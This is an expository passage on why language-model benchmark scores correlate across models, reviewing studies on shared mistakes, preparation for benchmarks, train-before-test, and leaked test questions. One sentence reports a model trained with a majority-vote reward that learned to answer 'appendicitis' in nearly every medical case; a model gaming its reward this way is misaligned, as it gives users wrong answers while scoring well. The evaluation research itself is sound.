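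Shared text could explain shared mistakes, since models trained on the same misconception could repeat it. But a baseline that assumes models choose among wrong answers at random is too low, because some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts three quarters of all mistakes and the other two attract an eighth each. When two models err independently, they will then choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were equally likely. The most common wrong option may attract mistakes because of the models' training text or the wording of the question.

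Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more. The analysis doesn't measure how much training text two models share, so it can't separate the effect of the corpus from other causes.

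The link with accuracy also appears in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure uses the probabilities a model gives to each option, and corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured similarity between models on a scale where 0 means that two models agree no more than expected and 1 means that they always agree with full confidence. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They leave the cause open.

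Faulty answer keys could contribute. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and models answer all 20 correctly. Those questions make up 4% of the errors of a model that is marked wrong on 500, but 20% of the errors of a model that is marked wrong on 100. Accurate models would then seem to share mistakes on questions where they gave the same correct answers.

The same caution applies to forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Overlapping training data is one of several explanations he offers. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three models. If half the events happen, and two models make forecasts around 50% that are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, with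 a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. So 0.77 is not good evidence that the models' forecasts are related.

### Agreement between models is not correlation between benchmarks

Even perfect evidence that models share mistakes would not explain the positive manifold, because the two patterns come from different comparisons. In a table with one row per model and one column per question, measuring agreement between two models means comparing their rows question by question. To correlate two benchmarks, an analyst averages each benchmark's columns for every model, then compares the two sets of averages across models.

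Agreement on wrong answers and correlation between benchmarks can each occur without the other. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a law benchmark and the same on a mathematics benchmark, but each misses questions at random and picks randomly among three wrong options. When two models miss the same question, they choose the same wrong answer a third of the time, as expected by chance, yet the benchmarks correlate at +1. Now suppose all models miss the same 300 of 1,000 questions on each benchmark, with the same wrong answers, and each misses about ten more at random. They agree on nearly all their shared errors, but the correlation between the benchmarks is about zero because only the random misses differ from model to model.

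Shared mistakes may still suggest that models have similar slopes, which would strengthen any correlation that compute creates. But as models become more similar, their scores also have less shared variation across benchmarks.

Knowing which questions models miss would be more informative than knowing which wrong answers they choose. If models learn in a common order, a strong model's mistakes should be mostly a subset of a weaker model's. Kim and colleagues' main measure can't show this, because it uses only questions that both models miss. Even if this pattern held perfectly within law and within mathematics, one model could be far ahead of another in one subject and far behind it in the other.

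## Are later models better, or better prepared for the tests?

One model can outscore another because its training gave it more knowledge or more practice with the kind of question on the benchmark. If developers have added more of this practice over the years, that practice explains part of why later models score higher on many benchmarks.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this practice "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about benchmark tasks during training, except training on the test questions themselves. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

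The most direct way to prepare a model for the tests is to mix instruction data (questions or requests paired with good answers) into the pretraining text, as the developers of Qwen 1.5, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo did. For StableLM 2, Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data to look more like question answering. A less obvious method is to choose the mix of training data by testing how different mixes affect benchmark scores, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3.

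Even a general quality filter can prepare a model for tests. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline was trained to recognise good text using Reddit explanations and instruction data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that the filter's developers chose this combination by testing candidates on benchmarks.

### Newer and older models with equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They included only models with a known number of training tokens, so that they could estimate pretraining compute. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

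accuracy = g + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + noise

Here g is the score from guessing, C is compute, and c is the level of log compute below which models only guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. The cutoff is November 2023 because technical reports began to mention these training practices in late 2023. Moving it to September 2023 or January 2024 led to the same conclusions.

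Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal compute, newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested the models again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, so both gaps shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

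After fine-tuning, models trained with more compute still scored higher, but their training date no longer mattered much. The equation explained 99% of the variance in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, up from 94% before it, and 96% of the variance in GSM8K scores, up from 90%.

The estimate for GSM8K is less certain than the half-point gap suggests. In a related analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the remaining lead of newer models at 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so a real lead of up to six points is still compatible with the data. For MMLU, the standard error is only 0.9.

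### Recreating the gap

If preparation explains the gap, preparing only some models should create a similar one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the same kinds of data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when both groups were fine-tuned further.

They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag. Researchers usually score these in "cloze" format, where the prompt contains only the question and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation. In MMLU, the prompt also lists the options, and the model picks one. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in cloze format, but led by more than 11 points on both when the questions were multiple choice.

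| Comparison | Gap before equal fine-tuning (points) | Gap after equal fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, newer and older models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, older models with and without preparation | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, older models with and without preparation | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze format | 0.1 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
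| HellaSwag, cloze format | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also made the reverse change, giving models MMLU in cloze format, and the lead of newer models fell to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. They conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, and "not because they necessarily 'know more'". Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, since the lead depends so much on the format.

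The format experiment also suggests how preparation can create a correlation. N can replace compute in the covariance formula as the input that varies between models. About 20 of the 56 models are newer, so N has a variance of 0.23. It adds 12.0 × 11.4 × 0.23 = 31 to the covariance of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in multiple-choice format, but almost nothing in cloze format. If scores on both benchmarks had a standard deviation of 15 points, a covariance of 31 would add about 0.14 to their correlation, entirely because of how the questions are presented.

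### How far the finding extends

The result is weaker on harder benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tests from Hugging Face's second leaderboard, and newer models led on all of them at equal compute. Fine-tuning all the models equally removed the lead on GPQA and MuSR. On BIG-Bench Hard it cut the lead by 40%, to 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. But it cut the lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and the remaining leads were statistically significant.

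The fine-tuning data may have been a poor match for these two tests. Most of its multiple-choice examples had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reduced MMLU-Pro to four options per question, newer models' lead after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Two thirds of the lead remained, so newer models may also have improved in ways that this fine-tuning did not provide.

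Newer models also led among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, though by less than among base models, and giving every model the same fine-tuning removed the lead. This may help explain why Zhang, Jin and colleagues found so little improvement over time, outside mathematics, among the best fine-tuned models at a given level of compute, since those models had already had some preparation for the tests.

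Later models therefore score higher partly because they are better prepared for the tests, but preparation doesn't explain the whole release-date trend. The comparison holds compute constant, and developers have greatly increased compute over the years. It also ends with models from June 2024, just before the first reasoning models, so it can't show how much of the progress since then comes from preparation.

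Preparation also differs between models of the same age. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues grouped the models by language, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. That lead also disappeared once all the models had the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Many models moved by different amounts on the two tests, so preparation can also make model rankings differ between benchmarks.

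### Preparing every model for every benchmark

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how much benchmarks disagree because some models are better prepared for them than others. They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on the same benchmark's test questions. They call this method "train-before-test" and use "direct evaluation" for the usual practice of testing models without this fine-tuning.

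They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs of models. Two benchmarks agree on a pair if the same model scores higher on both. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means two benchmarks rank all models identically, 0 means they disagree on half of the pairs of models, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs on which they agree is (1 + τ) / 2.

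Under direct evaluation, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. After equal preparation, the average tau was 0.76, which corresponds to 88% of model pairs. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so the average number of disagreements between two benchmarks fell from about 440 to 220. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Tau is usually smaller than other correlation coefficients for the same data. If scores follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation equals sin(πτ/2), where τ is tau. The average tau would then correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.73 before equal preparation and 0.93 after it. The 0.73 is about the same as the correlation Epoch AI found in its own matrix.

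Correlations rose most for benchmarks that had seemed unusual. NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions without answer options, had an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks under direct evaluation. Its correlation with three of them was slightly negative, so the positive manifold did not quite hold. After equal preparation, NQ-Open's average was 0.74 and every correlation in the table was at least 0.59.

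Tests of different subjects came to agree almost as well as tests of the same subject. The average tau between language understanding and the sciences, for example, rose from 0.33 to 0.71. Benchmarks can therefore appear to measure different abilities partly because developers have prepared their models for different kinds of test.

PC1's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. By the formula for equal correlations, this corresponds to an increase in the average correlation from about 0.69 to 0.85. The results within each family were more varied:

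| Models | Average tau, direct | Average tau, equal preparation | PC1's share, direct | PC1's share, equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% | 92% |
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.65 | 69% | 90% |
| Pythia | 0.25 | 0.88 | 61% | 89% |
| Yi | 0.25 | 0.30 | 48% | 67% |

The contrast between Pythia and Yi is the most informative. The eight Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text from the Pile, but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their rankings agreed poorly across benchmarks under direct evaluation, but agreed better than those of any other family after equal preparation. The Yi models differ in compute by less than a factor of two, and equal preparation hardly improved the agreement between their rankings. Preparing models equally can reveal a common ranking, but only if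 the models differ in something that affects all the benchmarks.

### Why uneven preparation lowers correlations

The covariance formula shows why equal preparation should usually strengthen the positive manifold. The two benchmarks in the earlier example gain 10 and 20 points per unit of compute, have noise with standard deviations of 5 and 10 points, and correlate at 0.8. Suppose preparation also varies between models, independently of compute, and shifts scores with a standard deviation of 10 points on the first benchmark and 20 on the second. Its effect on the correlation depends on how preparation for the two tests is correlated across models.

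| Preparation | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all models | 200 | 0.80 |
| Varies separately for each test | 200 | 0.44 |
| Varies for both tests together | 400 | 0.89 |
| More for one test means less for the other | 0 | 0 |

If some developers prepare for mathematics tests and others for reading tests, preparation adds variance that the benchmarks don't share, which lowers the correlation between them. Preparation raises the correlation when some developers prepare for every test and others for none, because it then affects scores on all the benchmarks. Fine-tuning every model equally removes both effects. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, equal fine-tuning raised agreement between almost every pair of benchmarks, so the first effect must have been larger among those models.

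Both kinds of preparation occur in practice. Newer models lead on both MMLU and GSM8K, which is an example of preparation for several tests at once. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a corpus chosen to resemble 39 diverse benchmarks also matched or beat DCLM-Baseline on ten benchmarks it did not target, so preparing for enough different tests can help with others.

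Preparing a model for a few tests improves its scores on other tests less reliably. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares two ways of selecting training text for the same seven benchmarks. With models of 1.34 billion parameters, the better method led by 1.2 points on those seven. The paper's published averages imply a lead of 3.9 points on four other benchmarks, so two corpora that prepare models almost equally well for the chosen tests can differ much more on others.

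Preparation can also help small models beat chance. Before fine-tuning, all the Pythia models scored at about chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so their differences in compute could not create a correlation between those scores and scores on other tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training the older models on 64,000 examples lowered the compute needed to beat chance on MMLU from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a 23-fold reduction.

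### Does fine-tuning create the agreement?

Fine-tuning might itself impose a common ranking, for example if some models learn any new task faster. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings with each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They measured it on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025. The models were all released before then, so none could have seen these texts in training.

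Under direct evaluation, rankings by perplexity had an average tau of only 0.48 with benchmark rankings. After fine-tuning for both kinds of test, the average rose to 0.74. The perplexity of base models before fine-tuning predicted their benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78, so the common ranking was mostly present before Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models.

For instruction-tuned models, the corresponding figure was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity is a less reliable guide to their abilities. The perplexity comparisons leave out the Gemma models because the testing software produced implausibly bad results for them on long texts.

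Some of the disagreement under direct evaluation came from noise or from the models' unfamiliarity with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues treated statistically insignificant differences between models as ties, the average tau was 0.58 before equal preparation and 0.77 after it. Putting five solved examples in each prompt, without any fine-tuning, raised the original average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the improvement from full preparation.

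The choice of benchmarks may have made the final agreement look a little too high. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them after fine-tuning, and those benchmarks might have agreed less well with the rest. They also left out a paraphrase recognition test that correlated negatively with almost all the others, which they blame on an odd prompt. Leaving out that test raised the average correlation before equal preparation, so it probably made the increase after equal preparation look smaller.

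### What remains is partly size

Preparing all the models equally does not show what causes the common ranking. The models in this study range from GPT-2 (released in 2019) to Qwen2.5 (2024), and pretraining compute varies by a factor of about 5,700 among those with published token counts. PC1 rises with compute after equal preparation, and a range this wide would produce high correlations between benchmarks even if compute were the only thing affecting scores on all of them.

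Zhang and colleagues also compared models of similar size:

| Parameters | Average tau, direct | Average tau, equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal preparation raises the simple average of agreement across the six size groups from 0.34 to 0.51. Agreement improves in every group but remains far below the 0.76 for all models together. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, two benchmarks still disagree on 36% of model pairs. Some disagreement is expected because noise matters more when models are close in ability, but much of the agreement in the full sample must come from differences in size.

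Compute still varies within a size group, too: Yi-6B had ten times as much training text as Pythia 6.9B.

The experiment also leaves out today's most important models, since none of the models tested has more than 14 billion parameters. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that would be easy for current models, and only two require the model to write out an answer.

### Equal preparation for reasoning models

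Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

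Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In the first stage, the model repeatedly attempts the one labelled question and is rewarded for correct answers, which teaches it the format. In the second stage, it attempts each benchmark question 32 times without access to the answer key, and attempts that match its most common answer to that question are rewarded.

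The first stage can be essential. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a model trained without it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because it was rewarded whenever its answers matched one another. Majority voting is also poorly suited to programming tasks, where correct solutions can look quite different from one another.

Like ordinary fine-tuning, the method made model rankings more similar across benchmarks. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Preparing and testing a small model on GSM8K took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation with this method, compared with 32 times as long with ordinary fine-tuning.

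Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In the published scores, the reasoning versions led by an average of 27 points. When all the models were given equal preparation, the lead almost disappeared, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept its advantage.

Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. However, they prepare the models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced several of the reasoning versions. A base model that catches up after this preparation may have learned to reason better as well as become familiar with the format. The model also trained on the test questions, without the answers. When Wang and Heckel held back half of MATH500 from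 training, scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so memorising the questions is unlikely to explain why the base model catches up.

The scores before preparation complicate the comparison too, because they come from the original papers, which may have used different test conditions. One reasoning model based on Llama appears to get worse with preparation, falling from 50.0% to 46.3% on MATH500, while its base model rises from 0.6% to 40.5%. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could hold back models that benefit from longer reasoning. In this part of the study they measured gaps between models on each benchmark, so the results don't show whether reasoning training strengthens or weakens correlations between benchmarks.

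### Larger models and other kinds of task

Direct evidence on larger models is sparse. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The base models' multiple-choice scores correlated only weakly with the instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical advice. But each developer tuned its own models, so the weak correlation could come from uneven preparation or from a real difference between recalling facts and giving good advice.

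Li and colleagues got much better predictions by asking the base models to choose the better of two responses. On a test of following complex instructions, this score correlated at 0.91 with the performance of the instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that base models differ, even before instruction tuning, in ways that matter for open-ended tasks but that ordinary multiple-choice tests largely do not detect.

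Two smaller experiments gave different results. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) trained four base models on the same 70,000 examples. The models ranked in the same order before and after on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 24. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned 13 checkpoints from a single model's training run, and the best checkpoint fell to third while the sixth rose to first. Checkpoints from one run are probably much closer in ability than separate models, so small differences can easily reorder them.

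Repeating the experiment on the leading commercial models would be difficult because some developers do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them, so it is hard to tell which kind of preparation matters more for these models. If every leading developer now prepares equally for all the well-known benchmarks, preparation adds little to the correlations among their models. But if the best-funded developers prepare more thoroughly for all of them, preparation explains part of the high correlation in recent score matrices, and train-before-test would lower that correlation.

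## Can leaked test questions produce the correlation?

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions spread to web pages and code repositories, and from there into training data. Researchers call this contamination. It differs from preparing a model for a kind of test because the model sees the test itself, and can then answer partly from memory. If some models have memorised many benchmarks and others few, benchmark scores will be positively correlated across models even if the models are equally able.

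### Copies and paraphrases

An exact copy repeats a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate changes a few words or numbers. A paraphrase, or semantic duplicate, poses the same problem in quite different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contain a different function that does the same job.

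Memorising a test's questions helps a model very little on other questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test questions and solutions. Accuracy changed little with up to ten copies, then jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to about zero, even for models trained on 316 copies. Models this small can't do competition mathematics, so a larger one might learn more from the same copies.

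Training on paraphrases of test questions can also raise accuracy on other questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on paraphrases of half the questions in MuSR, the test of reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It didn't rise on a similar test with detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so this is weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR. Training on paraphrases of MBPP questions raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. This effect could make scores on two programming tests correlate, but it is less likely to explain a correlation between programming and law.

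### When leaks raise correlations and when they lower them

Like uneven preparation, leaks can raise or lower correlations, depending on which models have learned the questions from which tests. Suppose that without leaks, scores on two benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation is 0.5, so their covariance is 50. Now suppose that for each benchmark, half the models have learned leaked questions and gain g points, regardless of ability. This gain has a variance of g²/4 across models. The covariance rises by g²/4 if the same models learned questions from both benchmarks, and falls by g²/4 if each model learned questions from only one.

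| Which models absorbed the tests | Correlation, gain of 8 points | Correlation, gain of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same half absorbed both | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| A separate random half for each test | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| One half absorbed the first test, the other half the second | 0.29 | −0.25 |

Some models might have trained on leaked questions from many benchmarks because they are newer. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence that contamination has increased over time and notes that websites and other datasets quickly copy new benchmarks. However, Su and colleagues found no sign that the benchmarks they tracked became easier for a model after their release. Any effect of newer models being more contaminated is already part of the release-date trend, so we shouldn't add it to the share of the correlation that release date explains.

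Model size could have a similar effect, because larger models memorise more from the same text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of four models and held back other questions for comparison. The table shows accuracy on the mixture of benchmarks:

| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
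|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

The largest model led the smallest by 10 points on the held-back questions, 19 points on questions that appeared four times in the training data and 25 points on those that appeared twelve times. A leak that reaches every model can therefore strengthen correlations by making scores on each benchmark rise more steeply with model size. With 144 copies, all the models scored about 95%, so a very heavy leak would weaken correlations by removing the differences between models.

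These models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, while many recent models have over 200. Longer training on new text makes models forget leaked questions. Twelve copies of the questions raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter but had no detectable effect at 300. Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies partway through OLMo-7B's training. Accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of the gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

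A model has less time to forget test questions that leak into the final stages of its training. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

Leaks also appear to change model rankings. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested forecasts of events, some of which had happened before the models' training data ended. Model rankings on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with rankings on 94 clean questions, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the clean set was small and about half of its questions were new. But if leaks affect different models on different tests, they should weaken the positive manifold in the same way.

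### How researchers look for leaks

The simplest way to look for leaked questions is to search the training data for word sequences from the test. GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the questions in some benchmarks this way. Such counts can be too high, because a match may contain only the passage that a question is about, without the question or its answer. They can also be far too low, because the method misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters that several developers use, and the best one removed only 6.5% of the semantic duplicates that the researchers had found for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, because the developers don't publish it.

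Spiesberger and colleagues used an AI judge to recognise paraphrases and found duplicates of every MBPP question and 76% of CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's data, although they searched only 1% of the pretraining text. "Contamination" may be too strong a word for the MBPP duplicates, because MBPP includes standard exercises, such as flattening a nested list, whose solutions will appear in any large collection of code.

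Another approach is to write a new version of an old test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, and they could barely tell the two sets apart. The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every size and version of Phi and Mistral did worse on them. The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets.

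Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests some memorisation, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had almost no gap even though their training data contained a few GSM8K questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose between model versions.

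*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a gap can appear because the new test is harder in some way its writers didn't intend. A new version can also fail to reveal contamination. If training on paraphrases of some questions raises scores on the whole benchmark, as it did for MuSR, it may raise scores on the new version equally and leave no gap.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method that needs neither the training data nor a new test. CoDeC measures the average log probability a model gives to the text of a question, first on its own and then with another question from the same benchmark in front of it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra question usually makes the text more probable by showing what the questions look like. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra question adds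 little and tends to disrupt recall. The contamination score is the percentage of questions whose text becomes less probable.

On models with known training data, CoDeC gave a randomly chosen training dataset a higher contamination score than an unseen one 99.9% of the time. Zawalski and colleagues then applied it to mathematics olympiad problems from different years, using six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Median contamination scores were 5 to 15 points lower for years after a model's training cutoff than for earlier years. These scores don't measure accuracy, so we can't tell from the drop how many correct answers came from memory.

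A high CoDeC score also doesn't prove that a model has seen the questions, because training on similar material can raise it. Unseen datasets with very varied content can score up to 60%. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored over 99% on everything because its chat training had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. CoDeC requires the probabilities a model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

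Most of more than 40 recent models had contamination scores below 80%, the level that Zawalski and colleagues treat as a warning. The largest models tended to have the lowest scores. A 1.6-billion-parameter model may gain more from a leak than a smaller one, but these results are not evidence that the largest models lead because they memorised tests. The largest models may have seen the same questions without needing to memorise them.

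### How much leaks could contribute

Training on test questions has produced large gains in some experiments. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on three copies of six whole benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 clean examples, scored 10.8 points higher on average than one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. The gains ranged from zero to 18 points. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a larger average gain, 18.7 points.

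To imitate a natural rate of paraphrasing, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four paraphrases of each of 125 MuSR questions. Accuracy on the other 125 questions was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. This may overstate the effect of ordinary leaks, since 5% of the examples were MuSR paraphrases and the models were trained on the full dataset ten times. For Olmo 3, about half of the difference came from a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning on clean data.

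We can estimate how much of the positive manifold these gains would explain. Suppose scores on every benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, and half the models trained on the test questions from every benchmark while the other half trained on none. A gain of g points then adds (g²/4) / 225 to each correlation. That is 0.07 for 8 points, the largest GSM1k gap, and 0.13 for 10.8 points. Leaks alone would have to raise those models' scores by about 26 points on every benchmark to produce Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73. Leaks would contribute more if the models that gained most were already the strongest, as in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, but that explanation also requires differences in size or ability.

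Leaks may matter more for coding benchmarks, which often use public code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, partly because some tests check for details that the task description leaves out. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled the paths of files in the benchmark up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files outside it.

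The same paper cites another finding that in 33% of successful fixes, the solution was already in the task's description or comments. This is easy to confuse with contamination, but it doesn't depend on training data. It makes the benchmark easier by giving every model the same hint. Even real contamination of SWE-bench Verified would raise its correlation with a law or science benchmark only if the more contaminated models also did better on the other benchmark.

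### Benchmarks newer than the models

The best way to rule out leaks would be to test models on benchmarks in several subjects, all written after every model was trained, and correlate the scores. No published study appears to have done this. Epoch AI's matrix, for instance, isn't limited to benchmarks newer than the models.

The LiveBench benchmark reduces the risk of leaked questions by replacing about a sixth of its questions each month and drawing many of them from recent competitions, news articles and datasets. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) tested 40 models on 18 tasks in six categories. Scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning correlated with one another, and language correlated fairly well with data analysis. Instruction following correlated only weakly with the rest. Overall LiveBench scores correlated at 0.91 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote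 for the better of two answers to their own questions.

These correlations are unlikely to come mainly from memorised questions, but leaks are still possible in LiveBench because some of its questions are older than some of the models, and others are modified versions of earlier tests. The models also range from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, so differences in size could produce much of the correlation. Among the 15 best models, the average correlation between categories in the published scores is only 0.27, and 13 of the 15 category pairs are positively correlated. Selecting models by their average score lowers this average correlation, because a model that is weak in one category has to be strong in another to qualify.

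White and colleagues also report that model rankings before and after each of two updates correlated at over 0.997. This is weak evidence about leaks, because most of the questions stayed the same. The second update replaced only 132 of 1,000.

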